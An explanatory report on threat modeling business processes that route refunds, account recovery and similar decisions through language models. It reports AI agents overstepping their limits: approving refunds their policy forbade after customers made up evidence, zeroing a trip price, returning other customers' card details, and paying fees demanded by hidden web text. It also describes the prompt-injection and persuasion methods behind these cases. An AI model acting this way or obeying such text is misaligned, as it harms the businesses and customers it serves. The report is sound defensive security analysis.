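# Threat modeling business processes that route decisions through language models

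## Threat modeling, and what a language model changes in a business process

Threat modeling is the practice of working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong, what to do about it and whether the response was enough. It comes from software security, where a team diagrams its program, looks for ways to attack it and corrects the design before the product ships. It also works on a business process, the ordered steps an organization takes to handle a case, such as a refund request, from first contact to outcome. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, advised companies to map procurement, sales and similar processes this way and to mark the points where control passes to another department or an outside partner.

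Many of these processes now contain a language model. Companies use models for refunds, account recovery, travel rebooking and billing disputes, according to *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), and the model's reply can often grant a concession or trigger a change to an account. This complicates threat modeling, because most of its methods assume components that, like a database, can't be persuaded to make an exception. In early 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* described the older methods as a product of deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable outputs. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

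The example throughout is an invented retailer whose customers send 11,500 refund requests a month. A language model decides 10,000 of them alone, averaging $60 each and none above $100. The other 1,500 are larger and go to a person. The model therefore decides about $600,000 of requests a month, in amounts so small that nobody would notice a single bad decision.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, organizes the practice around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he worded each question as he did.

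A team should answer "What are we working on?" with a picture that everyone involved can agree on. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it can lead a team to analyze everything that already exists, including parts that nobody plans to change. For the retailer, the picture has to include the chat window, the model, the order records, the software that pays refunds and the staff who handle the larger claims.

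The question "What can go wrong?" leaves out the word "threat" so that people can answer without first arguing over terminology. This matters more than usual here because the people who know most about refund fraud often work in support or finance and have never seen a security diagram.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it by changing the design, transferring it to someone else, or accepting it. Retailers already accept some fraud on small refunds, and a retailer with a model in its refund process may reasonably do the same if it has some idea of how much fraud it is accepting.

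"Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, changed the wording to "good enough". Shostack sees the appeal for beginners but thinks the change draws attention away from the long run, because "good enough" is hard to assess. A language model makes the question harder to answer, however it is worded. A team can infer a good deal about the next thousand cases from one successful test of a fixed rule, but much less from one correct answer by a model.

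### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Teams usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, which has symbols for outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) sets out the technique with some rules of thumb, such as that data never appears from nowhere and never passes from a person's head to a disk without a program in between. It also recommends drawing whatever lies outside the system as an outside party with no internal detail, because an attacker need not use the company's tools or follow its protocols.

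A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where the level of trust changes, so software must check the data or requests that cross it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as one example. In the refund process, the customer's message crosses a boundary to reach the model. A less obvious boundary lies between the model and the refund software, because the customer's message influences the requests the model sends to that software.

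STRIDE is a list of six threat types that analysts check against each element of the diagram. Spoofing is claiming a false identity, and tampering is changing data without authorization. Repudiation is doing something and then denying it, as when a customer receives a parcel and reports it missing. Information disclosure is leaking data, and denial of service is making a system unavailable. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system should have withheld. Microsoft recommends the list to novices but cautions that it may miss design flaws that analysts can find only by thinking like an attacker.

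Security analysts also treat rare faults differently than other engineers do. Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger a fault, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random. Microsoft notes that in a global service, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. At the retailer's 10,000 decisions a month, a one-in-a-million mistake would occur by chance about once in eight years, but a customer who has learned what triggers it can produce it at will.

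### How the model enters the process

Before the model decides on a refund, ordinary software assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains the retailer's instructions (the refund policy, the limits, the tone to use), the customer's messages, and retrieved documents such as the order history or an uploaded receipt. The model then produces more text. Some of it goes to the customer, and some may be a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as issue a refund or change an email address. The software adds the result of the call to the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

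A model connected to such functions is an agent. The test agent in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works for an imaginary shop and has 33 of these functions. An agent's permissions are what its tool calls can technically do, which can be much more than its instructions allow.

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which pass the form's contents to the database in a way that it can never read as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word)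 from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data.

Developers try to mark the difference with delimiters, labels for who is speaking, and written warnings. These help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured how models internally represent the source of text, and found that when the text's style conflicts with its label, models tend to go by the style. They therefore tend to treat text that sounds authoritative as if it came from someone with authority. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the source was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

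Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model depart from its operator's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user (Microsoft, 2025) and types the text to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

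For the retailer the two are nearly the same, since the person typing in the chat also uploads the receipt. Much work on agents aims to protect the user from a hostile web page or email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such safeguard in ChatGPT, which can show users the information about to leave the conversation and ask them to confirm. Asking the user to confirm a refund would not protect the retailer from fraud, because the user may be the attacker.

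### Persuasion, unprovoked error and the missing check

Suppose the agent refunds $80 for a mixer that arrived in perfect condition. This could happen in three quite different ways. The loss looks the same in the accounts each time, and people often call all three prompt injection.

The customer may have persuaded the model, which here means getting a favorable decision with a false or misleading story. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 130 requests that written criteria clearly required the model to deny, each because one piece of evidence was missing. The model saw the criteria, a fact sheet labeled as verified, and a customer's note labeled as unverified. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly denied an insurance claim for lack of proof of ownership. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although none was, and the model approved the claim.

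That reply contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for them would not have blocked it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in its own field, catching such attacks is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, a single made-up fact in the original request raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 percentage points in the four model families that Yao and colleagues tested that way. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that included no new fact added at most 3.1 points in any configuration. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) had similarly found that persuasion built around a company's policy worked better against customer service agents than emotional manipulation or stock jailbreak prompts.

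Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave simulated customers plausible stories and let them adapt to the agent's replies. Six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, failed in 28% to 48% of the basic attacks, even though the agent's policy explicitly prohibited what each attacker wanted. These figures somewhat overstate the fraud because they also count conversations in which the agent resisted the attacker but then failed to complete the legitimate part of the request.

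A model can also err without an attacker. As a control, Yao and colleagues sent a bland note about filling in the form at a kitchen table. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still approved 14.4% of the requests it should have denied, compared with 0.3% with reasoning on. Better fraud detection would not prevent these errors, because they don't involve deception.

Models can also refuse honest customers, and a defense against persuasion can make this more common. When the researchers instructed the models to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified, Haiku without reasoning became much harder to fool, but its approval rate for requests whose verified records now contained the missing item fell from 86.2% to 76.7%.

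The remaining possibility is that the software behind the model lacks a check. Say the retailer's instructions forbid refunds above $100, but the refund software pays any amount the model requests. This flaw exists before the conversation begins, and the model could pay out $900 whether a customer persuaded it to or it made a mistake. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) describes an expense system in which an employee submits a hotel bill along with a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve such things. If the model's judgment is the only control, the bill goes through. Shostack regards prompt injection mainly as a demonstration that controls have failed, and lists missing security engineering as a separate threat. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

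It is important to distinguish these failures because their remedies barely overlap. A retailer that blames prompt injection for every loss will probably buy filters, which address neither the false receipt nor the 14.4%. A check outside the model, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces and the model's output cannot change, would stop the $900 refund. It would not stop a false $60 claim within the limit unless the retailer's records contradicted the claim, and no database records whether a plate arrived broken.

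### The agent as a customer service employee

OpenAI suggests thinking of an agent as a customer service employee. The company has to trust the employee to give refunds and gift cards for the right reasons, but the employee deals all day with outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats. Companies expect customers to mislead staff sometimes, so they write rules and use deterministic systems to cap the refunds a customer can receive, rather than looking for staff whom nobody can fool. OpenAI advises builders to ask what controls a human in the same position should have, and to implement those.

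This seems right as a guide to setting limits, and the retailer probably already has such limits for its human staff. It is less reliable for predicting how the agent will behave.

One reason is that copies of a model share their weaknesses. Refund clerks judge somewhat differently, so a story that works on one may fail on the next, but a retailer with one model applies the same judgment in every conversation. When Yao and colleagues followed up with a made-up fact, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning approved 85.4% of the requests it had at first denied, across more than a hundred different cases. When a note claimed that a supervisor had already signed off, Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning approved 42.1% of the requests that clearly should have been denied, a weakness specific to that model. Related models can also share a flaw. An attack devised by Ye and colleagues worked to some degree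 on all six models they tried, but all six came from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about whether changing suppliers would help.

Uniformity also has an upside. GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model that Yao and colleagues tested, approved none of the clear denials under any condition they ran. Every copy of it would share that resistance, whereas a retailer cannot copy its best clerk. However, the study sampled the model only once per case, so for follow-ups to a denial the data are consistent with a true approval rate of up to 2.7%.

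An attacker can also make many attempts with little effort. A fraudster who phones a clerk spends time on each call and may reach a clerk who remembers the last one. Starting a new chat takes almost no time or money, and the lie takes no technical skill, since a customer only has to claim a document that the records lack. A story that works one time in fifty is hardly worth trying on a clerk, but an attacker can use a script to try it on an agent fifty times in an afternoon. Persistence alone may help less than this suggests. When Yao and colleagues sent third and fourth messages about 471 requests that three of the more resistant configurations still denied, they got one approval in 782 calls. Easy retries probably help most when the attacker keeps changing the story, the order or the account.

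The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, that a worker who senses something odd will stop and ask the boss, whereas a model tends to decide without asking. They admit that people get fooled too, and recall a caller who posed as a police officer and talked fast-food managers into strip-searching employees. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to eventually resist such manipulation better than a human agent would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

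Shostack objects to the habit of picturing the model as a person, because designers who do so start to expect guilt or remorse from it and assume that "Do not do X" will work as it would on an employee. A clerk at the retailer could lose their job for ignoring the $100 limit, whereas the model receives the limit as one more sentence in the same text as the customer's story.

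## Cases in which systems with a language model gave away accounts, money or goods

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through a support tool that contained a language model. Reporters wrote that the attackers had tricked the chatbot. Meta, which owns Instagram, told regulators that the tool had worked as intended and that other software had failed. The disagreement matters for threat modeling because the explanation a company believes determines whether it would try to make the model harder to fool or leave the model alone and repair a check.

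Few other cases are this well documented. Most of the rest are tests that researchers staged or attempted attacks with no sign that they worked.

### Instagram's account recovery assistant

Meta (2026) released its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March, promising to resolve account problems from start to finish. The assistant could reset passwords, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Its help for people who couldn't log in at all began with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's product page also lists changing a user's contact information as one of the assistant's functions.

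Account recovery is hard to secure because the person asking has lost the usual means of proving who they are. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), recovering a locked Instagram account could also take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, so Meta had a good reason to want a faster process.

The TechCrunch article *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes a method that hackers showed in a video they posted. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home, apparently to avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections. The attacker then asked Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to the target's account. The chatbot sent a verification code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and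 a button for resetting the password appeared. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

The verification code proved only that the attacker could read a mailbox the attacker had just named. No step connected the mailbox to the account's owner.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine, and date the start of the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 in that state. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It called the count an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. However, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram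 accounts were hacked* (2026) gave the total as "at least" 20,225.

Neither Meta's letter nor the Maine entry specifies whether the total covers only the United States. The state figures suggest that it also includes users in other countries. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the affected users, which would scale to roughly 6,700 nationally, a third of the total. This estimate is crude because thieves who want valuable account names don't choose their victims at random.

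The value of the accounts is much less certain. The hackers claimed that the short account names they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars, Krebs on Security reported. The Next Web found stolen names advertised on the messaging service Telegram (*Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Someone also took over the dormant account of the Obama White House, but Meta disputes that they did it through the chatbot. The security researcher Jane Wong got an account back in five to ten minutes, while other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

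### Two explanations of the thefts

In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, security experts said that attackers had persuaded a chatbot to reset credentials without verifying anyone's identity, a kind of attack they called prompt injection. If they are right, Meta had relied on the model to determine who owned an account, and the model got it wrong. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that nobody can block the whole class of such tactics, so chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

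Meta's letter instead describes a bug in what the company called "a separate code path". A locked-out user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address, but the software did not properly verify that this address matched the one on the account. It sent the link to a stranger's address when it should have rejected the request. In this version, the model collected the request but didn't have to judge who owned the account, because other software was supposed to refuse a wrong address. Even a model that could not be deceived might have passed on the same request, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would presumably have had the same flaw.

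The letter and the press reports also differ in some details. In the letter, Meta calls the tool High Touch Support and never mentions the Meta AI support assistant, although the copy posted in Maine has "Meta_AI_Support_Tool" in its file name. Meta describes a reset link, whereas the video shows a code. The letter and the reports are probably describing the same thing, but the public record leaves some doubt.

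Meta is probably right about the cause. Reporters could see only the conversation, while Meta could also see the software behind it, and a company lawyer signed the letter to the state's chief law enforcement officer. However, Meta had a reason to protect its assistant's reputation, and the letter includes no logs. The conclusion that the thefts depended on the missing check doesn't depend much on trusting Meta, because a working check would have blocked anything sent to an unknown address even if the model had acted on a false story.

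Calling the case prompt injection has less support. The attacker in the video made a plain request, and nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model departed from its instructions without seeing them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to functions that could skip the whole recovery process. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls.

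Meta's claim that the tool "functioned as intended" covers only the tool, which was meant to let people name an email address in a chat before Meta had identified them. Another component was meant to catch the wrong addresses. A threat model has to cover both the tool and that component, because the owner loses the account if either fails. The invented retailer would make the same mistake if its refund software paid any card number the model passed along, instead of only the card used for the order.

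A human support agent might also have given away the accounts, although *The Next Web* argued that one would have verified the caller's identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into giving away accounts. A clerk using Meta's software might also have assumed that it would reject a wrong address.

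### Why two-factor authentication stopped the takeover

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The attack replaced only the password, so the attacker couldn't provide the second proof when trying to log in with the new one. Nothing the attacker had told the assistant affected this check, because the login software enforced it separately.

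The evidence that two-factor authentication prevented thefts is fairly good, because the hackers and Meta agree. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it, and Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Attackers could still request password resets on protected accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Meta's count leaves those accounts out, so there may have been more wrongful resets than thefts. According to Analytics Insight's *Instagram Security Glitch Sparks Hacking Fears Despite Meta Fix*, however, Wong lost a secondary account despite having two-factor authentication, which conflicts with the other reports. If so, the thief may have used another method.

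This protection would fail if the recovery process could also remove the second factor. Meta's product page lists setting up two-factor authentication among the assistant's functions, but not switching it off. People also lose their phones, so a support team will eventually want a tool that can switch it off. If such a tool had relied on the same faulty check, an attacker could have bypassed both the password and the second factor in one conversation.

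Both protections were outside the model, but the location check was much weaker. An attacker who knows roughly where the owner lives can appear to be there by using a VPN, which costs a few dollars a month. The other protection required something that the attacker could not easily imitate.

The exact start and end dates of the attacks are unclear. Engadget cited reporting by 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, weeks before the official start date. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, and a spokesperson announced on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, though some of the later complaints may concern accounts stolen earlier. Android Authority relayed a claim that the fix had only removed a support button, but this came from a Telegram channel of people who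 traded in the method. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to repair the email check and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

### A travel agent with permission to edit the price

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, demonstrates a related flaw with a small example. Tenable's researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without programming, to create an agent for a fictitious travel company. The agent could create, look up and update reservations in a SharePoint file that the researchers had filled with invented customers and card numbers. It also had a price list for extras such as a spa day. The researchers gave it restrictive instructions.

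At first the agent refused to list its functions, but it did so after the researchers used a variant of a known prompt injection. They then asked it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The update function was meant to let customers change their travel dates or the number of guests, but its permissions covered every field in the reservation, including the price.

Tenable describes the request to change the price as a prompt injection, and the agent did violate its instructions. But only those instructions protected the price, so a convincing story about a voucher or a mistake could have had the same result. If the update function had accepted only dates and guest numbers, none of these would have changed the price.

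In the same test, the researchers obtained card details without tricking the agent. Tenable had given the agent a function that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit what a customer could see. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the function three times and returned the card details for each. The function apparently never checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking. As with the Instagram flaw, the software accepted an identifier from the conversation without checking whose it was.

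The data were invented, so nobody lost anything. Tenable designed the agent it tested, published no success rate, and sells products for securing such agents. The test therefore shows that the mistake is easy to make with a common product, but not how many companies have made it.

### Project Vend and the limits of judgment

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model's job included setting prices, which the agent at Tenable's travel company was not supposed to do. It also chose the stock and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

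That June, Anthropic reported that its employees had talked the model into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

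The shop lost money, partly because of the discounts and partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The losses were real but small, and the customers were colleagues who enjoyed seeing what they could get, so their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would try the same thing. Still, a company can lose money this way when it gives a model a legitimate power to make concessions and sets no firm limit on them. Unlike the permission in Tenable's case, the power to lower prices was appropriate, because a shopkeeper needs it.

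In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better records of what goods had cost. Another model acted as their manager. Once the manager was in place, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Several things changed between the phases, so it is hard to know how much the manager helped.

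*The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, where reporters forged documents in which a board suspended the manager's authority. The shop then went back to giving things away and ended more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to break the system as a test, but a second model that reads the same conversation and documents as the first can be deceived by the same kinds of lies.

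### Photographs of damage that never happened

A refund claim usually needs only a photograph as evidence, and image generators have made photographs easy to fake. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that a customer in China had sent a seller of live crabs pictures and videos of dead ones. The seller noticed that the number of males and females differed between the videos. The police concluded that the customer had fabricated the videos and detained the customer for eight days.

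A person caught that forgery, and no model decided the refund, but a model that decides refunds would receive the same kind of evidence. At the retailer, a photograph may be the only support for a claim that a plate arrived broken. Customers could always send a picture of somebody else's broken plate, but a generated picture can match the pattern of the plate they ordered.

Measured rates are harder to find than anecdotes. Forter, a company that sells fraud detection, estimated for *Wired* that AI-altered images in refund claims had increased by more than 15% since the start of 2025. Without a starting level, the retailer can't tell whether one claim in fifty or one in fifty thousand includes a false image. Nor can it tell whether fraud has increased or people who would have lied anyway have changed their method. The retailer could get a better figure by closely investigating a random sample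 of its own photographic claims, though the investigators would miss some forgeries.

### Hidden web text that tells agents to pay

The attackers so far dealt with the system directly, but the remaining cases involve indirect prompt injection, in which text on web pages targets agents that work for honest users. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real website that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. Text outside the visible part of the page presented a $3 license as the way to resolve the error and directed the agent to a card payment page. The site also had instructions for paying about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address.

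Zscaler, a security company, then built an agent with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash) and two of Meta's Llama models (3.2 90B Vision and 3.3 70B). The test ran in a closed environment and used no real money. Zscaler did not report how often each model would pay over repeated attempts. Several of the models were well behind the best available models by late 2026.

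It is unknown whether any real agent has paid. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the one demanded on the site, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker may have used the address in earlier schemes. The site also showed human visitors the demand for payment, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person.

The small price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that sums of $1 to $5 avoid fraud alerts and fall within the spending limits companies typically give agents. A limit of $100 per payment would not have stopped the purchase of a $3 license, just as the retailer's limit does not stop a false $60 claim.

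Zscaler found a second site, which impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official address. When the researchers also supplied the genuine DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Having a reliable source for comparison helped the models, as a delivery record would help a refund agent check a customer's claim.

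Some accounts of these findings went beyond the evidence. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* can give the impression that the scheme had already worked on real users. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses. Anyone who estimates how often such losses occur by counting database entries would count this one as a real loss.

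The security firm Forcepoint also found ten sets of hidden instructions on live websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* reports that one set was meant to send $5,000 through PayPal. Neither article gives evidence that an agent obeyed the instructions.

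In the broadest search, Google's threat researchers scanned monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for known injection phrases, had a Gemini model classify the candidates, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was harmless, consisting of pranks, notes to AI summarizers, and attempts by businesses to get themselves recommended. The few malicious examples were mostly crude. They increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number. The archive leaves out most social media, and because the search relied on known phrases, it would miss a page that lied about a license fee in ordinary language.

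### The cases by what failed

| What failed | Case | Loss | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software did not properly check that an email address belonged to the account | Instagram account recovery, April 17 to May 31, 2026 | Up to 20,225 accounts; resale value unverified | Real loss. Meta's letter to regulators gives the cause, and TechCrunch verified part of the attackers' video |
| Permission to edit a reservation included its price | Tenable's travel agent, 2025 | None; a fictitious trip went from $1,000 to $0 | Staged test of one agent, with no success rate |
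| Nothing tied a reservation to the customer asking about it | Tenable's travel agent, 2025 | None; the card details were invented | Same staged test |
| The model made poor decisions about discounts that it had the authority to give | Project Vend, 2025 | Small sums and some free goods | Real goods, but the customers were employees and reporters testing the system |
| The evidence for a refund was fabricated | Dead crabs in China, 2025 | One disputed order; wider losses unknown | Police finding in one case with a human seller; Forter's growth estimate has no base rate |
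| The model obeyed hidden web text, and the agent had no spending limit | Zscaler's payment test, 2026 | None shown outside the test | Real malicious site, staged payments by 4 of 26 models |
| Unknown, since no agent is known to have obeyed | Hidden text seeking $5,000 through PayPal, 2026 | None shown | Real web page, no evidence of a payment |

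## When a business must honor what its chatbot promised

The Instagram thefts depended on software that could reset passwords. A chatbot without such access can still cost a company money, because customers act on its answers and a court may hold the company to them. Even if the invented retailer's refund software rejected every payment above $100, the model could still write to a customer that a $900 refund was on its way. A threat model that covers only tool calls will miss that sentence. Analysts should treat a sentence as an action whenever a customer could reasonably act on it, such as by buying a ticket or letting a deadline pass.

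### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

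Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and later a flight back for C$845.38, then applied for the reduced fare on November 17. Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the dispute continued, and Moffatt took it to a tribunal that decides small claims in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Such a claim doesn't require a promise, and the chatbot had only misdescribed a procedure. An analyst who looks only for unauthorized offers and discounts would therefore miss a case like this.

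Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the page the chatbot had linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

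The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Two errors in its addition appear to have cost Moffatt $20, since the fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88.

Commentators on chatbots often cite the ruling, but it carries little legal weight. The law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. Courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a better-prepared company might have won on similar facts. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, because Air Canada gave no information about how it worked and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released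 ChatGPT.

### Rulings and guidance from 2025 and 2026

A more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot had answered that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither of them had, and had offered to book an appointment.

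Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that customers know such systems make mistakes. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had deployed the chatbot and could influence its replies. The court also thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer, though it cited no survey.

The judges added that Aesthetify would have been liable even under a more lenient standard, because patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications and a careful company would have foreseen a false answer. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The court took the ease of this fix as evidence that the company could have made it before launch.

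The court left open whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, so the ruling offers little guidance on customers who manipulate a chatbot. The ruling is also an injunction against misleading advertising and does not give any customer a right to a promised price. It was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Munich court ruling from later in May that likewise treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content. The false statements in that case harmed a publisher, not a customer who had relied on them.

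China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a user who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot also promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the chatbot was not the provider's representative and that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise because such output is so uncertain. The provider had displayed prominent warnings. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court also found no actual harm because the false information had not affected the user's later decisions.

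The German and Chinese courts disagree about how far people may trust a chatbot, but the facts also differ. The Chinese case involved a general-purpose assistant, while in the German case Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about the company on its own website, where customers have more reason to expect the company to know the answer. A retailer's refund chatbot is much closer to the German case, so a warning that "AI can make mistakes" probably gives the retailer little protection.

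*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, found no similar US decision as of June 2026. California, however, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Rivers did require carelessness for liability, although the decision hardly examines Air Canada's precautions.

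The UK's Competition and Markets Authority takes a similar view to the Canadian and German rulings. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. One of its examples is an agent that overlooks the company's extended returns period when deciding on a refund, so a retailer can get into trouble for wrong refusals as well as generous promises. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

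### Apparent authority and mistake

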